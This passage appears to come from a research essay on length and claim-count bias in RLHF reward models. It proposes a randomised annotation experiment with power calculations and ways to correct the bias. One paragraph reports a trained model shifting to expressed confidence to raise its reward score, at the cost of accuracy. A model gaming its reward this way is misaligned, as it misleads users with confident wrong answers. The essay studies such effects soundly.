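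Newer reward models don't all favour length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model chose between a wrong answer and a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded, while several newer models chose it less often when it was padded. The newer models' developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues describe the result as overcorrection.

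### Whether splitting would reduce length bias or recreate it

Splitting should reduce the advantage of padding, because an extractor that follows its instructions drops repetition and introductory phrases. Splitting also gives both responses the same layout. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one response had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. That advantage should shrink if annotators see both responses as lists.

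Padding with extra facts is different, because every fact gets its own line. B has about twice as many words as A and 2.25 times as many claims. If annotators rewarded the number of claims instead of the number of words, and to the same degree, B's advantage would grow slightly. Vague text could gain even more. One of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples states in 12 words that exercise helps with weight, body composition, health and well-being. An extractor could get four claims from it, as many as A makes in 49 words.

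Existing corrections for length wouldn't necessarily remove this preference for more claims. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) divides the reward into quality and length, penalises the length part during training and balances the data so that the longer response doesn't win too often. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) estimates the relationship between length and reward instead of assuming it is linear. Both methods would remove some of the preference, because long responses tend to contain more claims, but among responses of equal length, those with more claims would keep their advantage.

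Penalising length could make matters worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with increasing penalties for length. The average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. They conclude that the optimisation pressure had moved from length to another feature that raised the reward model's score. If making more claims also raised the score, a length penalty might produce short responses packed with claims. This is speculation, because Lamparth and colleagues didn't count claims.

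### A direct test

An experiment can separate the number of claims from the content by dividing the same text in two ways. The bread responses suit this well because each sentence makes two statements. A coarse list, with one line per sentence, has 3 lines for A and 6 for B. A fine list, with one line per statement, has 6 and 12. Someone would check by hand that both lists kept every condition and connection in the original.

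The researchers then choose a coarse or fine list at random for each response, show both lists beside the original texts and ask for one overall preference. If 60% of annotators prefer A when the lists are equally long and γ is 0.3, the four combinations should give these results:

| List for A | List for B | Lines for A and B | Share preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Coarse | 6 and 6 | 60% |
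| Coarse | Coarse | 3 and 6 | 55% |
| Fine | Fine | 6 and 12 | 55% |
| Coarse | Fine | 3 and 12 | 50% |

The quality of the responses is the same in every row, so it cancels when rows are compared. To estimate γ, the researchers subtract the log-odds in the last row from the log-odds in the first row and divide by the logarithm of 4. The middle rows test the shape of the formula. If each extra line added 5% to a response's support instead, A would get 56% with three lines against six but 53% with six against twelve.

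Other groups of annotators would answer related questions:

| Condition | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Both responses as paragraphs | Whether seeing lists changes preferences at all |
| One response as a list, the other as a paragraph | Whether a response gains or loses from the list format itself |
| One response rated alone, with a coarse or fine list | Whether people add when they compare responses but average when they judge one |
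| "Which response is more likely to contain an error?" | Whether finer splitting makes a response look more suspicious |

The last condition is needed because effects on suspicion and usefulness could cancel in the overall preference, leaving γ misleadingly near zero. Half of the annotators should also see a version of B in which claim 9 is true. If lists help people catch errors, they should raise A's share more when the claim is false than when it is true.

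The test needs many labels. Suppose the true shares in two conditions are 55% and 50%, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent labels per condition is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

Comparing the first and last rows of the table, at 60% and 50%, would require only about 385 labels in each row. If γ were 0.1, those rows would differ by about three points, and the test would need roughly 3,350 labels in each.

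These figures assume that every label comes from a different person judging a different pair. But annotators label many pairs, and one who likes long lists will tend to choose them. Researchers learn less from twenty of that person's labels than from one label each from twenty people. In Yang and colleagues' length-reversal test, the 300 repeated comparisons came from 12 lawyers, and the drop in support for the excellent outputs had a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 41 points. The interval would have been about half as wide if all the judgements had been independent, so the 300 comparisons gave about as much information as 80 independent ones. At that rate, the number of labels needed would rise from 1,560 to about 6,000.

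Repeated pairs cause a similar problem. If one line on a fine list reads awkwardly, it affects everyone who sees that list. Ten pairs with hundreds of labels each would measure the effect precisely for those ten pairs but reveal little about others. Several hundred pairs with a few labels each would be better, including pairs that differ by far more than 30 words. Hou and colleagues' analysis is a suitable model because it lets the effect of each feature vary between subjects and types of question. The analysis here should likewise let the effect of the claim count vary between annotators and pairs.

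### Correcting for the effect

The same random splitting lets a developer remove the effect when fitting the reward model. The developer records how many claims the annotator saw for each response, includes γ × ln(n_A / n_B) in the formula, and estimates γ together with the scores. The developer then leaves the term out when the reward model scores new responses.

Ordinary data from a single extractor can't be used to estimate γ, because each text always has the same number of claims, n. The reward model could add 0.3 × ln n to every score while γ fell by 0.3, and its predictions would be exactly the same. With random splitting, the same text appears sometimes with 6 claims and sometimes with 12. The score depends only on the text, so only γ can account for a difference in labels between the two versions.

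A developer wouldn't need to randomise every label. An estimate of γ from one part of the data could correct the rest, provided that the annotators and the interface were the same. If γ is 0.3 and annotators split evenly between A with 3 lines and B with 12, the correction raises A's share to 60%. An error of 0.1 in γ would leave a bias of 0.11 in the log-odds for every pair with three times as many claims on one side, enough to turn an even split into the 52.7% in the first example. The correction also assumes that dividing a sentence in two has the same effect as adding a separate claim of equal value. A simpler precaution is to give both responses the same number of lines, as in the first row of the table, which removes the bias term without needing to know γ.

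Either way, the developer should check the language model after training. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that reduced the overall correlation between reward and length on one set of prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction. They also surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases and found none with enough evidence to show that the method had removed a bias without creating another. To check a correction for claims, the developer would train one language model with it and one without, then compare the number of claims, length, expressed confidence and accuracy of their responses.
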